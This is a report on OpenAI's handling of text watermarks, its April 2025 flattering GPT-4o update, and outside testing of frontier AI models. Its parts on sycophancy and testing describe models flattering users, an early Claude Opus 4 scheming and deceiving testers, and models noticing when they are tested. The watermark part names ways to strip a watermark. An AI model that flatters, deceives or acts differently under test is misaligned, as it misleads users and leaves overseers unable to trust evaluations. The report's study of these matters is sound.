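A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, then uses a random number to choose one. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, the next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey". Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses this example to explain that a watermark replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anyone with the key can later repeat the calculation and check whether the text fits it.

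The easiest version to follow comes from a 2023 paper by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which Adobe summarises. Before choosing each word, the program uses the key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into a favoured list and a disfavoured one, then slightly raises the odds of the favoured words. The lists change with every new word so that the text doesn't keep repeating the same favoured words.

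If each list holds half of the vocabulary, someone writing without the key will use favoured words about half the time. A 200-word text would contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07. If a detector counts 140, the score is (140 − 100) ÷ 7.07 = 5.7. Chance alone would produce a score that high in fewer than one text in 50 million.

Editing weakens the pattern quickly because each list depends on earlier words. If each list depends on the previous four words, changing one word spoils the check for that word and the four after it. When someone changes 10% of the words at random, 59% (0.9⁵) still carry the signal, and the expected score drops from 5.7 to 3.3. When they change 25%, 24% still carry it and the expected score drops to 1.3, a score that about one in ten unmarked texts would reach.

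Short texts are also hard to judge. If 70% of the words in a 50-word passage are on the favoured list, the same share as in the longer example, the score is only 2.8. A watermark also cannot be added where only one word is right, so it is sparse in computer code and statements of fact.

Raising the odds of some words could make the writing slightly worse, so newer methods leave the odds unchanged on average. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text draws several candidate words from the model's probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament, in which the key and the preceding words decide each round, according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026). The Chinese science journalist 樊 (2026) gives a simplified example of OpenAI's current method in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. If "warm" and "cold" are equally likely, half of the possible keys raise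 the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average across all keys is still 50%.

### What the Wall Street Journal reported

OpenAI's first watermark was based on work by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years on a safety project there. At the end of 2022, he said OpenAI planned to present the work in more detail within months, but it did not.

The Wall Street Journal described the tool in August 2024, citing internal documents and people who knew the project. According to The Decoder's (2024) summary of the article, the tool had been ready for about a year and was supposedly 99.9% effective given enough text. Employees had argued about it for roughly two years. One person told the Journal that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button" (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*).

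OpenAI ran two surveys in April 2023, and the software developer Willison (2024) quotes the results from the Wall Street Journal. In the first, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users thought cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and almost three in ten expected to use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a competitor did not.

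In early June 2024, staff discussed the watermark again and decided to look into less controversial alternatives. They also wanted a plan by autumn to influence public opinion and legislation on the subject. Without one, they wrote, "we risk credibility as responsible actors."

The user survey is the best evidence for the revenue explanation. Michigan's hospital managers may never have known that preventing infections could cost them income, but OpenAI had asked its users whether a watermark would make them use ChatGPT less more than a year before the June discussion. The survey doesn't measure how much revenue OpenAI risked losing. People often say they will leave a product and then stay, those who use ChatGPT less may keep their subscriptions, and many users paid nothing.

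### Missed essays and false accusations

"99.9% effective" most likely refers to the detection rate, the share of ChatGPT's texts that the detector recognises. The figure does not measure the false positive rate, the share of other texts that the detector wrongly flags, which matters far more to an honest student.

Suppose a million students each hand in an essay, and ChatGPT wrote 100,000 of them. A detector with a 99.9% detection rate finds 99,900 of these and misses 100. Its false positive rate determines how many of the 900,000 honest students it flags.

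| False positive rate | Honest students flagged, out of 900,000 | Honest students as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 0.01% |

The share also depends on how common cheating is. If ChatGPT had written only 10,000 of the million essays, about half of the students flagged at the 1% rate would be honest.

Whoever runs the detector sets the false positive rate by choosing the minimum score that counts as a watermark. In the 200-word example, a cutoff of 2.3 gives a rate of about 1%, and a cutoff of 4.3 gives about one in 100,000. The stricter cutoff would still catch most unedited watermarked texts but would usually miss one with 10% of its words changed. Google lets users of its SynthID detector set two cutoffs, and the detector labels scores between them "uncertain".

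OpenAI said in 2024 that the tool's false positive rate was low but gave no number, and it did not publish the tests behind the 99.9% figure. The tool was therefore not a validated method in the sense defined earlier, and outsiders who accused OpenAI of withholding a proven detector were relying on an internal claim.

### OpenAI's reasons for holding back

On the day the Journal's article appeared, OpenAI added an explanation to an older post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The company wrote that the watermark survived local changes such as paraphrasing, but that people could easily remove it by translating the text, having another AI model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. The last method presumably works because the calculation with the key included the characters, so a detector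 run on the text without them gets different results.

In one set of tests, a detector could still recognise watermarked text after people had heavily paraphrased it, but it needed about 800 tokens on average, or some 600 words, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Paraphrasers tend to leave short phrases intact, and a long text keeps enough of them for the watermark to be detected. But the United Nations University describes a 2025 technique that removes most of the watermark from some kinds of text by rewriting only the words where the model had the most choice.

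The watermark would thus have caught many students who pasted ChatGPT's answer into an essay, but few who took a minute to run it through another model first. This is a good reason not to treat unmarked text as human, but a weaker reason to have no watermark at all. Brookings, an American think tank, argues that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that people can identify most text from popular models. The machine-learning researcher Raschka notes that someone who tries to remove the mark without knowing which words carry it has to change many words, and may make the text worse.

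OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing tool for people whose first language isn't English. The detector checks the words against a key and ignores style, so it wouldn't mistake their own English for a machine's. But it would show when they had used ChatGPT, and a teacher might then treat help with grammar as cheating. OpenAI could have reduced this risk by limiting who got the detector, and its staff had discussed offering it only to educators or to companies that help schools find plagiarism.

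OpenAI's remaining objection was that even a low false positive rate produces many false accusations across a huge volume of text, as in the example of the million essays. It was instead researching signed metadata, a digital label that would give no false positives. But a student who copies the text into a new document leaves the label behind, so metadata would have been little use to schools.

OpenAI once offered a classifier that tried to recognise AI writing from the text alone, but withdrew it in July 2023 because it was inaccurate, TechSpot reports. After that, the company could reasonably be cautious about releasing another detector. By offering the classifier, OpenAI also showed that it was willing to help people detect AI writing when doing so didn't single out its own product. The classifier was supposed to recognise AI text in general, so it gave ChatGPT's users no reason to switch.

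OpenAI's technical reasons for withholding the watermark are hard to separate from its commercial ones. Willison points out that a determined cheat can use a model that doesn't watermark. This makes the watermark less effective, as OpenAI argued, but OpenAI also loses every user who switches for this reason.

### Google's decision and the problem of moving first

Google added its SynthID watermark to text from its chatbot Gemini without waiting for a law to require it, and published the method in *Nature* in 2024. In a live test of about 20 million responses, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text. In a separate experiment, people who compared the two kinds of answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Google also released the method as open source, according to The Decoder.

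The live test is good evidence that a watermark doesn't have to make answers worse. It couldn't show whether users would leave once teachers could check for the mark, the risk OpenAI had asked about in its survey.

Google may have had less to lose. It earned most of its money from advertising, while OpenAI depended on ChatGPT. Marking text is also a smaller step than releasing a detector. The open-source release let other developers mark their own models' text with their own keys, but checking Gemini's text takes Google's key, so students had little to fear from the announcement. A company that trains its models on text from the web can also use a watermark to keep its own output out of the training data. None of this proves what Google's managers were thinking, but it shows that similar technology could carry quite different risks for the two companies.

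Competition makes watermarking more expensive for the company that does it first. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million a year from people who use AI to write. If only one watermarks its text, it loses $15 million of its business to the other. If both do, users can't avoid the watermark by switching, and each company loses only $2 million from people who give up on AI writing. Neither wants to go first, and if one does, the other gains $15 million as long as it holds off. A rule that binds both reduces the cost of watermarking from $15 million to $2 million.

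OpenAI's survey asked about the case that would be costly for the company, in which a rival does not watermark. We can therefore infer little from the answers about what users would do if every large company marked its text. Even if a rule required all companies to watermark, people could still avoid it by running openly published models on their own computers and leaving the watermark out.

### The law in December 2026

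Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a way that software can read. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026. A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that companies had until December 2 to make their older models comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

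The Act exempts AI that only helps with standard editing, such as correcting grammar. Under a separate and much narrower rule, publishers must tell readers that text is AI-generated only if it informs the public on matters of public interest. This does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and taken responsibility for it. An AI-written article can therefore carry an invisible watermark without a label for readers.

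A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with the marking rule. According to Wilson Sonsini, the law presumes that companies following the code comply, while others must show that their own approach is equally good. The code acknowledges that no single technique is reliable enough alone, and according to UNU it excludes texts of fewer than 200 tokens. About 190 organisations have signed it. A study for the European Commission (2026) assessed text-marking methods partly by how well they withstand editing and how hard they are to forge. Forgery matters because it could make an innocent writer look like a cheat.

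California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the European rule, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes, but it requires large AI providers to mark only images, video and audio, not text. The United States has no federal watermarking requirement, according to CEPA, a think tank. An American company that serves Europe must therefore mark text there but not at home.

### What the companies did once the rule applied

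Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was the first to act among the companies that had not already been marking text. It said it was adopting a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the European law, and applied it worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to one region. A headline in TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* included a prediction that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers", but it is unclear whether it lost any. By December Anthropic had extended the watermark to older models, as the law required. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists schools, journalists and researchers among the groups that can apply to use the company's detector.

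OpenAI followed on October 5, 2026. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company said it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere the watermark is off by default, but businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch it on for some of them. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

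The company calls its new method textGrain and has published some test results, all with a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector recognised about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. In an editing test, detection of 400-token texts fell from 92% to 66% when testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

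These results make OpenAI's caution look more reasonable, unless the tool it had in 2024 was much better. A school that used textGrain at this setting would flag one honest student in a hundred and miss most cheats who changed a quarter of the words. Stricter settings are possible. The French company Mistral published its own watermark on December 2, the deadline for older models. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91% to 95% with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

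OpenAI did watermark other media. It began adding SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and it let the public check both, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The company had long said that fake images and recordings were the greater danger, and a paragraph is easier to rework than an image. But people who hand in ChatGPT's writing as their own also have more reason to avoid a watermark than people who make pictures with it, so both explanations fit this difference too.

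OpenAI's main objections to text watermarks still applied in October 2026. Rewording could defeat the mark and false positives remained a problem, but European law now required a watermark. OpenAI's compliance does not prove that its objections were excuses, because it had to obey the law whatever its doubts. Its choice outside Europe is better evidence of its motives. It left the watermark off wherever the law allowed, although a watermark costs almost nothing to run, according to Anthropic. OpenAI says that starting in one region gives it "room to learn from real-world use". Fear of losing users to rivals without watermarks would lead to the same decision, although that fear should have been smaller by then, because Gemini and Claude's new models both carried watermarks.

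The regional launch also lets OpenAI check its 2023 survey against what people do. If users do object to a watermark, use of ChatGPT for writing should fall in the EU compared with similar countries outside it. If use doesn't fall, lost revenue will be a poor reason for leaving the watermark off elsewhere.

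## A flattering ChatGPT update released against testers' doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Some of the company's expert testers had sensed that something was wrong, but users in a trial liked the update, and OpenAI sided with the users. As with the watermark surveys, the company had some evidence of what its users wanted and may have been protecting its business. But its release process also had no test for flattery, so the only evidence against the trial's figures was the testers' impressions.

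### How ratings can teach a model to flatter

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model may agree with a false statement, praise a hopeless business plan, or assure someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. A reply can be sycophantic even if it contradicts the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers that they did what was right for them.

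One cause is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether users like it. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the company scores two possible answers out of 10.

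| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and usefulness | 9 | 6 |
| Likely rating from the user | 5 | 9 |
| Combined score if user ratings count for 20% | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Combined score if user ratings count for 50% | 7.0 | 7.5 |

With these invented scores, training favours the honest answer until user ratings count for about 43% of the total, and the flattering one beyond that, even though nobody at the company asked for flattery. User ratings are still useful, because a thumbs-down often means the answer was wrong. But users rate an answer before they know how its advice will turn out.

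To measure sycophancy in 11 leading models, Cheng and her co-authors took the answers that clearly approved or disapproved of what a user had done, and calculated the share that approved. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. The researchers also chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong. Other readers had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The 49% gap depends partly on whose advice the models were compared with. The human advice came from professional columnists and popular Reddit replies, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, and both may be blunter than a friend would be.

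Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, instead count the arguments a model gives for and against what the user is inclined to do. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses people's ratings of a chatbot, including how uncritically it agrees and how obsequious it is. In one test, chatbots designed to be sycophantic scored more than two standard deviations higher than chatbots designed not to be.

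### OpenAI's account

OpenAI published two explanations of the April update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the release, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, explains the decision in more detail.

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including adjustments to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say how much weight each signal had.

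The company put new versions through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No result published |
| Hands-on testing by experts on the staff | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
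| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. The company launched the update despite a few experts' subjective doubts because its results were good and users in the trial had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

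The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What employees told the New York Times

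Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a less favorable account of the decision in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, and the most important details about the launch come from unnamed sources.

Four employees said that users in the trial preferred the new version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI has said in its explanations that its trials track patterns of use, but it does not mention this result there. The omission matters because daily use is much more closely tied to revenue than a thumbs-up is.

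A member of the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had thought HH felt off. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in testing. Both could be true if the testers discussed the problem among themselves but left it out of their formal findings. But if the people who approved the launch knew about the channel, they had a more specific warning than OpenAI admitted.

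Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. A spokesperson said that OpenAI looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The article quotes neither of them saying that daily use decided the April launch. The claim that "performance metrics won out over vibes" is the reporters' own summary.

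### Money or a missing test

OpenAI had a commercial reason to want people to use ChatGPT more often. At ChatGPT's size, an update that led 1% of weekly users to return on one extra day would bring five million more visits a week. Even visits from non-paying users mattered, because OpenAI needed billions of dollars from investors, who could see user growth as a sign of future income.

The main rival explanation is that organisations usually favour measurements over impressions when the two conflict, and a charity might have made the same decision. The testers apparently had no measurement of how much more flattering HH was than the version it replaced, and OpenAI had not published any record of how often their impressions had been right before. Their hands-on testing was therefore not a validated method in the sense defined earlier, however good their judgement was in this case.

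OpenAI could have used existing sycophancy tests. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI did not have one. But most earlier tests, as Cheng and colleagues point out, checked only whether a model agreed with a user's explicit claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A model could pass such a test and still praise a bad idea, as ChatGPT did when it told one mocking user that a plan for a "soggy cereal cafe" "has potential". The broader measures described above all appeared after the April update, so OpenAI did not ignore a proven test of the fault it missed. It could still have made a rough test with little effort by giving the old and new versions a few hundred bad ideas and counting how often each approved.

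The lack of a sycophancy test may reflect OpenAI's priorities. The company had been tracking ChatGPT's use for two years, while its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. But there is no evidence that anyone kept a sycophancy test out to protect usage. The safety tests that could block a launch were mainly about malicious users, so staff may not have seen an overly agreeable chatbot as the same kind of danger.

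If OpenAI had had a good test for sycophancy, a very bad score would probably have stopped the launch. The company gave up whatever extra use HH brought within days once people complained, and a clear warning beforehand would have spared it the embarrassment. A mildly bad score might have made no difference. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after the release that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and those included the March version that OpenAI then restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI was willing to leave hundreds of millions of people with a model it knew was too flattering, though it did so to keep a better product and not simply to increase usage.

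### Whether people come back for flattery

The revenue explanation only works if flattery brings in users, or if OpenAI at least believes it does. Cheng and her co-authors found some support for this in experiments with 2,405 people. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends, but they rated its answers about half a point higher on a seven-point scale and were more willing to use it again.

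Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

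In another experiment, the same researchers assigned 1,364 people to use one of the three chatbots, or none, for three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than people who used the other two. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

Conlon and Schwardmann got a different result. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, sometimes after talking to an ordinary chatbot and sometimes after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

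These results are compatible because Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it. Cheng and Ibrahim instead compared flattery with neutral or critical answers. People may like some flattery without wanting more. The subject probably matters too, since people may want sympathy more when describing a quarrel with a friend than when choosing investments.

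Flattery may not be what made HH popular. GPT-4o was already flattering before April, and the same update changed its memory and gave it fresher data. Users may have come back for those improvements, and OpenAI could not learn which change they liked from a trial of the whole package. The published experiments can't settle the question either, because they mostly measured people's stated intentions or a single choice. OpenAI could find out much more easily how flattery affects use over months, but it has not published the figures from its April trial.

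### After the withdrawal

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that fully addressing sycophancy would take larger changes to how companies train their models.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again, then retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. *User Detection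 and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes a similar split in online discussions, where some users feared that ChatGPT validated harmful thoughts and others valued its support as a form of therapy.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI was under more competitive pressure than ever and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let users choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT. The memo is better evidence for the revenue explanation than the April launch, because by October OpenAI's managers knew the risks of flattery and believed that a less flattering chatbot was losing them users. They still did not make GPT-4o the default again.

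Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, but there had been no significant trend in either direction since 2024. Competition therefore does not seem to be pushing companies towards more flattery, since that should have made newer models more sycophantic. There has also been no visible improvement across the industry since OpenAI promised its tests. However, the messages were about economic decisions, so the study could have missed changes in how models respond to people in distress.

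Participants in the same study were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o, a larger difference than the extra flattery made. A company can apparently make a chatbot more popular by making it more useful, and so has less reason to rely on flattery.

### Lawsuits and regulators

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his own life that April, sued OpenAI. The company had already released GPT-5, so the suit can't be the reason that model was less validating. By November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how often flattery causes a crisis, since some of the people might have become ill anyway.

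Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states sued on October 14. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to increase engagement and make users dependent. This second allegation is close to a legal version of the revenue explanation.

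On the same day, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits on behalf of individuals, following a dozen earlier ones. California's courts are handling many of the suits together. Families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. If the families win, OpenAI will have to weigh possible damages against any gain in daily use. Their lawyers can ask for internal documents, which might include the results of the April trial, which only unnamed employees have described so far.

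Regulators have focused on children and people at risk of suicide. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders were part of a study, not an enforcement case.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know are children to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. But the law does not require companies to test updates for sycophancy before release, and OpenAI itself decides how bad a score must be to stop a launch.

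## Independent testing and auditing of frontier AI models

Most outside testing of frontier AI models happens by agreement with the developer. The developer usually chooses the testers and decides what they may see and for how long. As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a developer to hire an outside auditor, though Illinois will require it from 2028.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep control of testing, since a bad result can delay a release. But the tests are less proven than document-review software or courtroom recording, and by autumn 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic supported some form of compulsory outside review.

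### Who tests, and on what terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers may ask whether a model can break into a computer network, help a novice make a biological weapon, or deceive the people supervising it. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run evaluations, as do private groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

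What testers can find depends on their access. Anyone can question a model that is on sale, although the company's terms of use may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards. Invited testers may get access to the model some weeks before release, to a version without the usual safeguards, or to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. A few reviews also examine a company's own arguments. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage people's work. In its published review, METR agreed with the main conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning.

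Testers who accept confidential access may lose some freedom to publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had seen sensitive information. It said the other reports on its website had not required such approval. Even if the approval made no difference to the GPT-5 report, it is a problem that readers can't tell.

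### What a bad result can cost

The fee is the smallest cost of an audit. The US Chamber of Commerce has estimated the fee at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Suppose an audit costs $500,000 and a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day. If the auditor finds a fault that takes four weeks to fix, the delay costs $140 million, or 280 times the fee. A rival may also release a model in the meantime, and a published fault can lead to a lawsuit.

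Some developers have accepted such costs even though no law required it. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it often schemed and deceived, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version instead and published Apollo's advice. That July, OpenAI postponed a model that people could download and run themselves, saying it needed more time for safety tests, and released it in August. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models that summer and published the results.

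In other cases developers cut testing short or published safety documents late. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. Its sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later.

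The shortened testing fits the revenue explanation best, because a company that delays a release to test longer can lose revenue to competitors. OpenAI's reply could also be true, and nobody outside the company can say whether longer testing would have found more problems. Google's late document is weaker evidence because Google had tested the model before release, so publishing the document late kept information from the public but did not speed up the release.

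### How far the tests are validated

Some tests of ability come close to being validated in the sense defined earlier. METR, for instance, times skilled people on software tasks and records which ones a model can finish. This shows fairly well how the model compares with people on those tasks, but not how likely it is to cause a disaster, which is what a regulator would want to know.

Even scores for ordinary usefulness can mislead. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, although the models of the time did well on programming tests and the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. AI tools have since improved so much that the 19% figure can't be used to judge today's models. Test scores could still overstate or understate how useful a model is in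 practice.

A model that fails a dangerous task may succeed with better equipment. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that OpenAI's May 2026 advice on third-party evaluations emphasises how much performance depends on the tools, memory and budget that testers give the model. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, compares testing the model alone to crash-testing an engine without the car. A dangerous result is therefore much more informative than a reassuring one, which may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

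Testing can also miss rare faults. If 3,000 test conversations contain no dangerous answer, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, by the rule of thumb used for Sedasys. At that rate, a chatbot that handles a billion messages a day would give a million dangerous answers daily. Testers can find faults sooner by searching for them deliberately than by sampling at random, but they find only the kinds they think to look for. For example, OpenAI's checks on the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users did not include a test for flattery.

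Models may also detect that they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Anthropic reported later that year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in about 13% of the conversations in one set of automated checks. Good behaviour in those conversations may not carry over to ordinary use. This problem has no close parallel in the earlier cases, because documents don't change when someone tests the software that sorts them.

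Evaluators also have few shared standards for deciding whether a model is safe enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest teams could get the same scores on the same tests and still disagree about that.

On this evidence, an audit that certifies a model as safe can't be called "proven but unadopted", because nobody has shown that such a certificate predicts which models will do harm. A developer can have honest doubts about it.

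### Practices that need less proof

Three simpler practices fit the description better: publishing test results, giving outsiders access, and reporting incidents. None of them depends on a test's ability to predict the future. Publishing the results of even a poor test is useful because it lets other people see the test's flaws. Incident reporting is long established in other fields. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and other aviation staff since 1976.

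There are reasonable objections even to reporting. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone else make one, and companies have trade secrets to protect, though redaction addresses much of this. It is also hard to show that reporting alone prevents accidents, just as it was hard to show that publishing hospital infection rates alone prevented infections. But reporting costs a developer little compared with delaying a release, and mainly limits its ability to keep bad news private.

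To validate a safety test, researchers must check whether bad scores predict trouble, which requires the scores of many models and records of what those models later did. Developers hold most of this data. A company that keeps its data private makes its own tests harder to validate, and may then cite the lack of validation as a reason not to make testing compulsory.

### Industry's case against compulsory audits

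In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, asked for comments on AI accountability. Its *Required Evaluations* (2024) summarises the arguments. TechNet, a technology trade group, said requiring independent audits was premature. HRPA, a human resources group, said there were no mature standards for judging bias in hiring software, and that audits could be burdensome and might violate intellectual property rights. The Business Roundtable wanted companies to assess themselves. BSA, which represents software companies, favoured compulsory internal assessments.

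Several of these groups represent businesses that use AI rather than develop frontier models, and some were discussing hiring software or health insurance. Their opposition can't have come from fear of losing revenue from a delayed frontier model, so the complaint about missing standards had support outside the companies with the most to lose.

Among supporters of compulsory audits, the Certification Working Group argued that audits cost little compared with developing the technology. This is plainly right for frontier developers, because the state laws discussed below apply their main duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a $500,000 audit would be 0.1% of that. Protofect said that companies have few incentives to hire outside auditors unless the law or their customers insist. Another commenter, Farley, thought that any market pressure would probably favour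 lax audits.

The objection about standards is harder to answer, but waiting may not produce them. American anaesthetists wrote their monitoring standards when malpractice costs were high, before anyone had tested the monitors in a large trial. NTIA concluded that independent evaluations should be compulsory "where warranted", and that requiring them would encourage better evaluation methods.

Developers' positions have changed. OpenAI told NTIA that voluntary commitments should suffice for matters such as pre-release testing. In September 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had never before supported a federal requirement of this kind.

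The change is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the revenue explanation, but not with a more careful one, because a rule that binds rivals too costs a company less than acting alone, as with watermarks. The bill would also replace several state laws with a single set of duties. OpenAI may also have changed its mind about the danger after AI agents caused a series of incidents that summer.

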